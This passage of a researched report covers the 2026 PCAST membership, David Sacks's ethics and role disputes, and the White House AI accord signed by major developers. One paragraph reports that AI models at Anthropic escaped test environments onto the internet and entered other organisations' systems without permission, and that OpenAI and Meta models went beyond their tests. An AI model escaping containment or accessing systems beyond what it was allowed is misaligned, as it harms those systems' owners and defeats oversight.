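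| Michael Dell | Founder and chief executive, Dell Technologies | Left university without a degree | Computer hardware | Servers |
| Jacob DeWitte | Co-founder and chief executive, Oklo | Doctorate, nuclear engineering | Small nuclear reactors | Energy |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of Coinbase, chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up | Bachelor's, computer science | Cryptocurrency, neurotechnology | None directly |
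| Larry Ellison | Co-founder, executive chairman and chief technology officer, Oracle | Left university without a degree | Business software | Cloud |
| David Friedberg | Investor, founder of The Climate Corporation | Bachelor's, astrophysics | Farming technology, venture capital | Investment |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive, Nvidia | Master's, electrical engineering | Semiconductors | Chips |
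| John Martinis | Professor of physics, University of California, Santa Barbara | Doctorate, physics | Quantum computing | None directly |
| Bob Mumgaard | Co-founder and chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Doctorate, applied plasma physics | Fusion power | Energy |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Doctorate, electrical engineering | Semiconductors | Chips |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Co-founder and chief executive, Meta | Left university without a degree | Social media | Models |

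Twelve of the 13 are executives, company founders or investors, and one is a university researcher. Catz and Su are the only women. In the report that Scientific American reprinted, Nature counted at least nine billionaires and put the combined wealth of the corporate chiefs at more than $900 billion.

*7 of 13* (Buntz, 2026) groups seven members as chief executives or co-founders of technology companies: Zuckerberg, Ellison, Catz, Huang, Su, Dell and Brin. Their companies are also the most directly involved in AI. Between them, Meta, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle train large models, design chips, build servers and rent out computing power. Andreessen and Friedberg invest in technology companies. DeWitte and Mumgaard work outside AI but want to sell electricity, which AI data centres need in large amounts.

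This is much stronger evidence of an emphasis on AI than the wording of the 2025 order. Martinis is the only specialist in quantum computing, although Google also has a large quantum programme, and two members specialise in nuclear energy. The usual press summary, "AI and quantum", is therefore slightly inaccurate. Mervis (2026), in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, described the list as heavily skewed towards those two fields.

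The backgrounds of the twelve business people and the one scientist also overlap. Martinis, the scientist, shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for work fundamental to quantum computing. He played a leading part in Google's effort to build a quantum computer and has since been involved in two quantum start-ups, as Timmer pointed out. ExecutiveGov still placed him at Google as well as at the university. So the council's one academic has commercial experience, and probably commercial interests. Among the business people, Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all earned doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), though Su has been an executive for many years.

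Two of the members had served on the council before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush, according to Taylor. Friedberg co-hosts the technology and politics podcast All-In with Sacks. The White House did not explain how it chose the 13, and the order did not require an explanation.

### Who was missing

The most notable absentees were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted on the day that both were absent and that nobody from Microsoft had a seat. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) added Apple and Amazon to the list of absent companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also had no one on the council.

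These gaps leave the AI industry oddly represented on the council. Its first members included people from two companies that train large models, Google and Meta, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main business is such models. Oracle has two seats, whereas Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest cloud services, have none. Microsoft's absence also breaks with recent practice. Craig Mundie, its research and strategy chief, sat on Obama's council, according to a 2019 Business Insider article, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, sat on Biden's.

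Several explanations have circulated, with little evidence for any of them. Daring Fireball openly speculates that Apple's Tim Cook, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Andy Jassy and Jeff Bezos were happy not to have seats on a council that might embarrass them later. No public record shows whom the White House approached or who declined.

Loyalty and money don't predict the list very well either. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to Buntz, and Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, but neither got a seat. Zuckerberg got one even though Trump had written in August 2024 that he could "spend the rest of his life in prison" for supposedly plotting against him in the 2020 election. Mervis does count several of Trump's biggest supporters in the technology industry among the members, so political support may well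 have helped, though it was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient.

The White House could also have added any of these people later, since nine seats were open and more names had been promised. A seat on a part-time advisory panel may not have been worth much to a company with its own contacts in the administration.

### How the membership compares with earlier councils

On earlier councils, university researchers usually outnumbered people from industry. The table uses Nature's counts, which leave out the chairs.

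| Council | Members | University researchers |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | Not given | At least 10 |
| Barack Obama | Not given | At least 10 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 13 | 7 |
| Joe Biden | 28 | 19 |
| Donald Trump, second term (March 2026) | 13 | 1 |

Taylor gives a different figure for Trump's first council, eight university scientists out of 15 people, probably because the two counts describe different groups. Nature's count matches the attendance list in PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020), which names the chair, Kelvin Droegemeier, and 13 other members. Seven of the 13 worked at universities or academic medical centres and six at companies. Taylor counts everyone who "served" on the council, a total that can exceed the membership on any one day. Abraham Loeb of Harvard and Daniela Rus of MIT joined only at that June 2020 meeting,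 according to Lewis-Burke's *PCAST issues recommendations to grow research and workforce opportunities*, and AIP reported that Darío Gil of IBM left soon afterwards for the National Science Board.

Droegemeier was a university meteorologist before he joined the government, so including him would give eight academics out of 14. The fifteenth person, from industry, was presumably a chief executive who served at some other time, because Taylor counts two chief executives on the first-term council and the June 2020 list has only one, H. Fisk Johnson of the household products company S. C. Johnson. Neither outlet published the names behind its figure, so this reconstruction could be wrong in detail, but that would not affect the comparison because academics make up just over half on either count.

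The new council's industry members also hold different kinds of jobs from their predecessors. According to Taylor, industry members of earlier councils were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, under presidents of both parties. Five of the seven on Trump's first council had such jobs. Biden appointed Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, for example, whereas Trump appointed its chief executive. Exceptions include Su, who was already running AMD when she joined Biden's council, and Eric Schmidt, who was running Google when he joined Obama's.

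Rank matters because chairing a study can take tens of hours a week. The head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to find that time, so more of the work would probably fall to staff, working groups and the co-chairs. Compared with a chief scientist, though, a chief executive has easier access to the president and the authority to make commitments on a company's behalf.

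Two-thirds of the members of Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, and almost half were women. Three of the new council's 13 members (Brin, Huang and Su) belong to the National Academies' engineering branch, the National Academy of Engineering, according to the academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Martinis has served on a National Academies committee that assessed whether quantum computing was feasible.

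A fairer comparison might be with the first batch of members in 2019, since both lists were openly incomplete. That batch also drew heavily on industry, and the chemist Birgitta Whaley of the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic among the seven. Showstack (2019) reported in *Industry leaders dominate Trump's science and tech advisory council* that John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, complained of "minimal representation from academia and none from civil society". In 2026 FABBS, the federation of behavioural and brain science societies, wrote that Trump's first council had similarly favoured industry over academia. It may have had the first seven members in mind, since the description does not fit the council's later membership.

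However, the industry members in 2019 had more scientific training. According to the profiles that Thomas and Ambrose published, five of the first seven members had doctorates, in subjects from materials science to neuroscience. Four of the 13 people appointed in 2026 had doctorates. The only chief executive on the earlier list, Johnson, has a doctorate in applied physics.

### The argument over expertise

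Criticism began on the day of the announcement. Some of it concerned conflicts of interest, but most scientists objected first to the appointees' range of expertise.

The evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper of the University of Pittsburgh criticized the appointments on Bluesky: "Not a single biologist and only one university researcher." He argued that this left the country "unbelievably ill prepared for an age of biotechnology". Two members work near biology, Friedberg in farming technology and Ehrsam in neurotechnology, but neither trained as a biologist. Cooper's objection holds by the administration's own standard, because Trump named advanced biotechnology in the 2025 order alongside AI and quantum computing, then appointed specialists in AI and quantum computing but none in biotechnology.

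Timmer, who is science editor at Ars Technica and has a doctorate in molecular biology, made a broader complaint about basic research, which aims to understand something rather than to make a product. He wrote that nobody interested in how such research leads to new technology would have chosen this council, which seemed to him better suited to investing in "well-proven commercial technologies". That description fits chips and cloud computing, but it is a poor fit for fusion and quantum computing, which were not yet established businesses and still depended on difficult physics. His underlying point still holds, because the federal government funds a large share of American basic research, mostly at universities, and only one member works in a university.

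Other organisations found nobody from their own fields on the list. FABBS contrasted it with Biden's council, which had held a meeting on the uses of behavioural and social science in 2023 and published a report on the subject in early 2025. AERA, the main American association of education researchers, pointed out in *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) that PCAST also advises on education policy, including matters that affect the federal Institute of Education Sciences, and that earlier councils had reflected "the full breadth" of science and technology. Biden's White House had advertised that breadth in 2021, listing its council members' expertise in a dozen fields, from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science.

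The council could have included more sciences. Four of its 13 members come from chip and cloud companies, two of them from the same company. No panel of that size could include every science, though, and specialist societies can be expected to want their own specialists on a presidential council.

"Historically, PCAST's membership reflects the president's science and tech priorities," Evans told Nature. Deborah Stine, who worked on the staff of Obama's council, made the same point to the journal Science, in a remark that Rock-Torcivia quotes. The appointments fit that pattern, since AI and quantum information science are the first two items on the administration's list of research priorities, and it wants to quadruple commercial nuclear power by 2050. But Evans also called the group "a handful of billionaires and tech executives" with narrow expertise, and said it was about what one would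 expect from this administration.

The reply explains the list but doesn't show that it is a good one. A president hardly needs a council to tell him what he already thinks is important. Members can also propose subjects themselves, as Obama's council did with pandemics, and a narrow membership could do the most damage there. A council without a biologist, a doctor or an earth scientist is less likely to propose such a subject, and would have more trouble judging the work if it did.

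A second defence is that the members are better qualified than headlines about "non-scientists" suggest. Laura Greene, the physicist who helped lead the Biden council's report on AI, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology". Four of the 13 have doctorates and three belong to the engineering academy. Su is in both groups, so six have formal distinction in science or engineering. Degrees are also a poor measure of someone like Huang, who has spent decades in the chip industry. FABBS went too far when it wrote of members with "minimal experience in science, research, or policy". But the qualifications are all in computing, engineering and physics, so although they answer the charge that the members are not technical people, they do not address Cooper's objection.

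The council can also consult outside experts, as Biden's council did for its AI report. For example, a study of drug development could consult biologists without appointing any to the council. This helps once a study is under way, but it has less effect on the choice of subject or the final vote, which belong to the members and the White House.

The open seats were the best reason to wait before judging the council's balance. In 2019 the White House released an industry-heavy first list, then within weeks named two academics, the engineers Shannon Blunt of the University of Kansas and Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska of Ohio State University. "As promised, we're announcing additional voices from academia," Droegemeier said, according to E&E News. By June 2020 the council had an academic majority. Nine further appointments in 2026 could have changed the balance almost as much. If all nine had gone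 to university researchers, academics would have held 10 of the 22 outside seats.

In 2019 OSTP said in advance that the next group would include "several" academic researchers, but in March 2026 the White House promised more members without saying where they would come from. Timmer doubted that adding academics would achieve much, because basic research was not a priority for the administration and the new members might have no useful role. According to Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, Martinis was still the only academic scientist on the council on 9 April. No further appointments seem to have followed by late October.

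## David Sacks's move from White House AI adviser to co-chair

On 26 March 2026, the day after Trump appointed the 13 members, Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had used up his 130 days as a special government employee. He was leaving his post as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto but would carry on as co-chair of PCAST. The cryptocurrency news site DL News quoted him as saying that in that role he could make recommendations on "not just AI but an expanded range of technology topics". He also planned to keep promoting the framework for AI legislation that the White House had published six days earlier, Bose reported for Reuters.

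Sacks is a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he co-founded in 2017. He helped Trump raise money from the technology industry in 2024 and hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024).

Sacks was already co-chair, because the 2025 order had attached that role to the Special Advisor post from the start. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, addressed a letter to him as the council's chair in March 2025, and the caption of a January 2026 photograph from Davos in Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) also gives him that title. He had held both posts for 14 months and was now giving up the advisor post, though Fox Business described the co-chair role as an expansion of his duties.

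Officials also gave conflicting accounts of whether Sacks was giving up the adviser role. A senior adviser to the president told Fox Business that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar", which reads more like a compliment than a description of his legal position. After the Bloomberg interview, an administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Sacks no longer held the job. The newsletter Wyde reported that the White House would not name a replacement.

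### Counting the 130 days

The 130-day limit applies to any period of 365 consecutive days, not to the calendar year. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the rule, counts any day on which the person receives government pay or does more than trivial work. An afternoon of official phone calls therefore counts as a full day.

The table shows when someone who started on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, would have reached the limit. The first two dates come from a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), and the other two were calculated without accounting for public holidays.

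| Pace of work | 130th day |
|---|---|
| Every calendar day | 29 May 2025 |
| Every business day | 25 July 2025 |
| Monday to Wednesday each week | 17 November 2025 |
| Two days a week | Never more than 105 days in any 365 |

The person working three days a week would have to stop in November but could resume on 20 January 2026, when the first day of work drops out of the 365-day period. After that, old days drop out about as fast as new ones accumulate.

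Sacks did not serve his days consecutively, and the published quotations from his interview do not show which period he was counting. He worked about two days a week if the 130 days covered his whole time in the post, or about two and a half if they all fell within the previous 365 days. Both are believable for someone with a job in California. Either way, the limit explains a pause better than a permanent departure, because he could have worked again as older days dropped out of the 365-day period. He may have wanted to leave, or the White House may have wanted to end the argument over his hours.

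### The letter about his hours

That argument had been public since at least the summer of 2025. On 17 September, the administration's 167th business day, Warren, four other senators and three members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had already exceeded the limit. They asked him to list every day he had worked, name whoever in the White House was keeping count, and say whether he had held meetings or answered official emails while in Silicon Valley. They requested a reply by 1 October.

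The signatories were also concerned about money. As a special government employee, Sacks could keep working for Craft Ventures, and being paid by it, while he shaped policy for industries in which the firm invested. Ordinary federal employees have less freedom to do this. They argued that Congress had accepted looser rules for temporary staff only because their jobs were temporary, and cited a report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

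The White House had already told the San Francisco Standard in July that it counted only the days Sacks worked as AI and crypto czar. Craft Ventures added that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

This way of counting is sound in principle, because the rule limits days of work, not how long someone holds a title. But it is hard to apply to a venture capitalist who advises the president on technology. A conversation with the founder of an AI company could be government business, Craft's business or both, and Sacks was presumably the only person who could say which. Without a daily log, neither the signatories nor the White House could show whether he had kept to the limit.

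Exceeding the day limit might not have settled whether Sacks still qualified as a special government employee. The ethics office ties that status to "days of expected service", so much depends on what the White House expected when it appointed him. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, doubted that good faith motivated his departure. It also objected that his job was too broad, because special government employees are supposed to supply narrow expertise and Sacks worked on policy that affected every agency dealing with AI or cryptocurrency. That objection seems stronger than the one about days because it does not depend on records that only the White House has.

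The doubts lasted until he left. *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), an article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, notes that his long stay had puzzled people, given the 130-day limit.

### The waiver and his investments

Federal employees normally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive this ban for particular holdings, and the White House did so for Sacks in a memorandum of 5 March 2025, noting that the conflict rules for special government employees assume that they serve "on a temporary basis". The case for the waiver therefore became weaker the longer he stayed, which is why his critics cared so much about how many days he worked.

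According to Newser, a White House memo disclosed that Sacks had sold more than $200 million in digital-asset investments. That figure covers cryptocurrency and related holdings, so it does not show what he did with his AI investments.

He also kept substantial investments, at least indirectly, as a general partner at Craft Ventures. Warren and the other signatories described him as "deeply invested" in AI and cryptocurrency companies through the firm and his other holdings. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Sacks, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, lists the defence contractor Anduril, the AI coding start-up Replit and the cryptocurrency platform BitGo among Craft's investments. Craft exited BitGo in 2026. The list does not show Sacks's share of each investment.

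In December 2025, the month Trump signed the order against state AI laws, NPR's *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position* (2025) reported that Sacks was still facing questions about conflicts of interest, despite the waiver.

### Can he still be co-chair?

The 2025 order, as printed in the Federal Register, ties the co-chair role to the Special Advisor post, not to Sacks by name. Under a literal reading, he would have lost both his council seat and the co-chair role when he left that post.

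Trump could have reappointed Sacks as a member from outside government, but an outside member can be at most a vice chair. To keep him as co-chair, Trump had to amend the order or depart from it.

The clearest public basis for Sacks's position is the White House release of 25 March, which names him as co-chair. It shows what Trump wanted, but a press release does not amend an executive order, and this one came out a day before Sacks announced that he had left his post as White House AI adviser. As of August 2026, the Federal Register listed no amendment to the order. It is unclear whether Trump signed a separate appointment.

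The gap probably has little practical effect. A president can change his own order at any time, and this one gives nobody the right to enforce it in court. The gap could matter if an agency resisted a request for information, since the power to make such requests belongs to the co-chairs. But Kratsios, whose position is not in doubt, could sign the same request.

It is also unclear whether Sacks is a special government employee as co-chair. PCAST members normally are, but the reposted article reported that he had given up that status. If he holds it again, his council work counts towards the same 130 days and the conflict rules still apply to him. AInauten News' *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda*, an automated summary of an Axios report from 30 March, describes the new role as free of ethics constraints, which could be right only if he does not hold that status.

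### Influence after leaving the White House

Sacks lost formal power. As Special Advisor, he had helped carry out the December 2025 order on state AI laws, but a co-chair of PCAST can only advise. A technology news article, *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), predicted that he would be much further from the centre of power.

The first months partly bore this out. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Sacks as stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of the administration's AI policy, was preparing to leave, and influence was passing to a wider group that included Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Sacks also disagreed with Trump in public. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take shares in leading AI companies, Sacks called the idea a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation,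 while Trump hinted that he liked it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

The best evidence that Sacks still had influence comes from the same period. In May, the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing the most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in AI and could let China catch up.

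Sacks was arguing at the time that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By his estimate, a 90-day review would use up between a third and a half of the lead if it delayed a company's research as well as its product release. A review need not delay research, but the comparison helps to explain why he fought the plan so hard.

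It is unclear from this episode how much of the change was due to Sacks, because company chiefs were making the same case and Trump already disliked regulation. The episode is also weak evidence about the council, because Sacks seems to have made his argument directly to the White House, without a PCAST study or vote. Basu describes him as a "powerful outside adviser" with direct access to the president. He also has political influence of his own, having endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million that supports Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and opposes candidates who want tougher rules.

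### Sacks's views on AI safety

Sacks set out his position most fully in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). At a Politico event on 16 September, he blamed advocacy groups and the media for a "fear-mongering playbook" (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*). He said developers were responsible for the safety of their products, would be liable if something went wrong, and needed no new regulation.

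A few days earlier, Sacks had told the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models, to go ahead and do so. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies to agree to hold back. He objected to what he saw as their conditions: an exemption from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a "cartel", and a government approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

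His suspicion of the companies' motives has some basis. An approval process can protect established firms from new competitors, and a company that has passed one may escape blame more easily later.

His alternative has two weaknesses, however. Antitrust law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to hold back a product, so their request for an exemption was not obviously a pretext. Liability also works best when a court can make the company pay for the damage afterwards. It deters ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that injures its user, but protects much less against the kind of catastrophe Coxon had in mind, in which the damage would exceed what a company could pay and there might be no one left to sue.

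Two days before the Politico event, Trump had called AI executives' requests for federal regulation a "hoax". He and Sacks had long agreed on the subject, and Rozen presents Sacks as echoing Trump, so the remark may not reflect Sacks's influence.

### Sacks's position by December 2026

News outlets described Sacks's role differently. CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of a September interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, in which he said that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Reuters called him an "outside tech adviser" the same week. Neither label is a formal title, and the two are compatible, since the first describes his influence and the second his distance from any government office.

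On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, described him as Sacks's successor. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists the other leaders as Ferguson, Michael and Kupor. Sacks was not among the four, and it is not known whether he wanted a place. A full-time government job would have been hard to combine with Craft Ventures.

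Clayton's "AI czar" title is only a nickname, and leading the task force does not by itself make him Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. If he had formally taken over that post, the 2025 order would have made him co-chair of PCAST in place of Sacks.

Basu still described Sacks as co-chair on 23 September, and no later announcement appears to have changed this. Sacks was therefore most likely still co-chair in early December 2026, with no other known government post.

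## The council and its members from April to September 2026

PCAST does not appear to have done any public work in the six months after Trump appointed its members. Searches of news coverage and the wider web found no first meeting, agenda, subcommittee, report or letter to the president from April to September 2026. They also found no new members, departures or staff appointments, so the council probably still consisted of the two co-chairs and the 13 people named in March. The White House had promised details of the first meeting but does not seem to have published any. Rock-Torcivia reported a 90-day deadline for the first recommendations, which would have fallen on 23 June, but no recommendations are known to have been made by then.

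This evidence is not conclusive. The Federal Register publishes notices of PCAST's public meetings, and the Department of Energy announced the meetings of Biden's council there. The searches did not cover the Register's own listings or OSTP's, and the press can miss a notice there. Working groups can also meet in private, so some members may have started a study without announcing it. But reporters would have been unlikely to miss a public meeting that included Zuckerberg, Huang and Ellison.

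Earlier councils started much faster. A notice of an open online meeting of Biden's council appeared two days after he named its members. Trump's first council met while it was still incomplete, so the nine empty seats in 2026 do not explain the silence well. The lack of an executive director may explain it better, since somebody has to arrange the meetings and prepare the agenda. The 2025 order also sets no schedule, so the co-chairs were under no pressure to hold meetings.

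### Other routes to the president

Several members were still active in Washington outside the council. Formal council advice ends in a public vote and a report. In company lobbying, an executive or a hired lobbyist asks officials for something the company wants. Personal access means the president takes someone's call or invites them to dinner, whatever they then discuss. Lobbying and personal access often overlap, because the head of a large company nearly always has some business before the government when meeting the president.

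Huang lobbied Trump directly for Nvidia before he joined the council. Fortune (2025) reported that the two met on 3 December 2025 and discussed export controls on Nvidia's chips. On the same visit to Washington, Huang also attended a closed-door meeting with Republican senators. He argued that Nvidia should be allowed to offer China its most competitive chips because Chinese buyers would not accept weakened ones. The administration had already announced an unusual deal in August 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China, seven months before it appointed the heads of both companies to the council.

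On 24 September 2026, Trump gave a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Huang and Su sat at Trump's table with their spouses, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026), and Zuckerberg was also a guest. The dinner put two council members whose companies want to sell more chips to China near both presidents. But executives from outside the council also attended, with Musk at the same table and Altman, Pichai and Bezos in the room.

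Access to Trump evidently did not require a council seat or agreement with him. Also that week, on 27 September, he had a private dinner at the White House with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who was not a council member. It was reportedly their first one-to-one meeting. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models and stronger government oversight. Trump had publicly mocked him for posing as a "perfect little angel", as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) recounts in *特朗普将在白宫宴请AI巨头* (2026), but said before the dinner that they would discuss regulation.

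### The luncheon of 29 September

Two days later, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted technology executives for lunch in the East Room of the White House. Johnson said beforehand that they would look for the right balance between innovation and regulation, and that AI needed neither a moratorium nor heavy rules.

Isenstadt and Curi obtained a list of 31 people who had accepted invitations to the lunch (*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, 2026). It includes 18 business guests other than Sacks, only three of whom (Zuckerberg, Huang and Su) were council members. Both co-chairs were also on the list, Kratsios as a White House official and Sacks under his venture capital firm's name. Google sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, although its council member is Brin. This suggests that the White House invited people for the companies they run and paid little attention to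 who was on PCAST. Nothing in the accounts of the lunch indicates that it was a council meeting or that anyone spoke for the council.

A Reuters photograph of the lunch shows all three members, along with Musk, Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who stood in for Altman. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left.

The day's main result was the White House accord, a pledge signed by Trump and the heads of six companies on the safety of advanced AI. The table shows that the signatures had little to do with council membership.

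| Company | Guest at the lunch | On the council? | Signed the accord? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Yes | Yes |
| AMD | Lisa Su | Yes | No |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | No | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | No | No |
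| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | No | No |

Su's missing signature is probably not significant, since AMD mainly makes chips and the accord concerns companies that train and deploy advanced models. But Nvidia is also mainly a chip company, and Huang signed. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more, because both develop their own models and the accord does not cover them.

The guests also discussed many towns' opposition to new data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed to win the towns over by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

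### Who wrote the accord

Two council members, Zuckerberg and Huang, did much of the work on the accord, acting as company chiefs rather than as council members. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to the state dinner, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Zuckerberg talked to Huang about principles that the executives could take to Trump, then circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped to gather support for it. Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

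All of these sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to give Zuckerberg the credit or the blame. But two news organisations separately reported the same outline, and Zuckerberg spoke for the accord outside the White House, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

The accord was signed five days after the state dinner. The council could not have acted that fast, because it must give 15 days' notice of the public meeting at which it votes. The public first saw the accord when Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, that evening.

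### What the companies promised

The document, titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has one page of text and one page of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI. Some accounts, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

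*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. The accord included no dates, but the companies added some on 3 December, after meeting Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The last column shows these dates, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Promise in September 2026 | First dates |
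|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. Cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
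| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The structure resembles the way companies check their accounts, with internal staff, an outside auditor and a board committee each reviewing the work of the layer below. It depends on having a standard to audit against. In accounting, outside bodies set that standard, but here each company is to write its own minimum standards and may hire its auditor a month before those standards exist. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

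Recent incidents prompted the passage on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their tests. Zuckerberg was therefore drafting safety promises for the industry shortly after a safety failure at his own company. That failure gave him useful experience of the problem, but also a reason to prefer promises that Meta could accept.

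None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a level of risk at which a company must stop training a model or delay its release. Amodei had been asking for a similar requirement. He signed anyway, but told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, sees this as an important and overlooked concession by Trump, who had suggested a week earlier that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expects the meetings to lead to a self-regulatory organisation like the one for American stockbrokers. The companies had wanted protection from antitrust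 law before they coordinated on safety. A pledge cannot change that law, but the president's signature may make them less nervous about meeting.

### Why Trump calls it "morally binding"

The accord is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties for companies that ignore it. Although the president signed it, it is neither a law nor an executive order. Because it had no legal force, Trump pointed to the standing of its signers at a press conference after the lunch. He said the accord was "almost like a constitution" because "the biggest people in the world" had signed it and he had signed it as president (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

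The phrase "moral obligation" also suited Trump politically, because it let him announce something on safety without regulating anyone. Polls and protests over AI were a problem for him, but he had spent the month dismissing calls for rules, and on the morning of the lunch he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

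The signatories may have business as well as moral reasons to comply. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, and the others need permits, contracts or friendly treatment in court, so breaking a promise to Trump could hurt their businesses. He might not punish any of them, though, given how much he wants the companies to grow.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported divided opinions on the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Rugaber,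 Weissert and Kinnard also noted that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised, or had promised it before.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono (2026) called the voluntary scheme a positive step "in many ways" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but said it left questions about governing the most advanced models unanswered. In the commitment's text, the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

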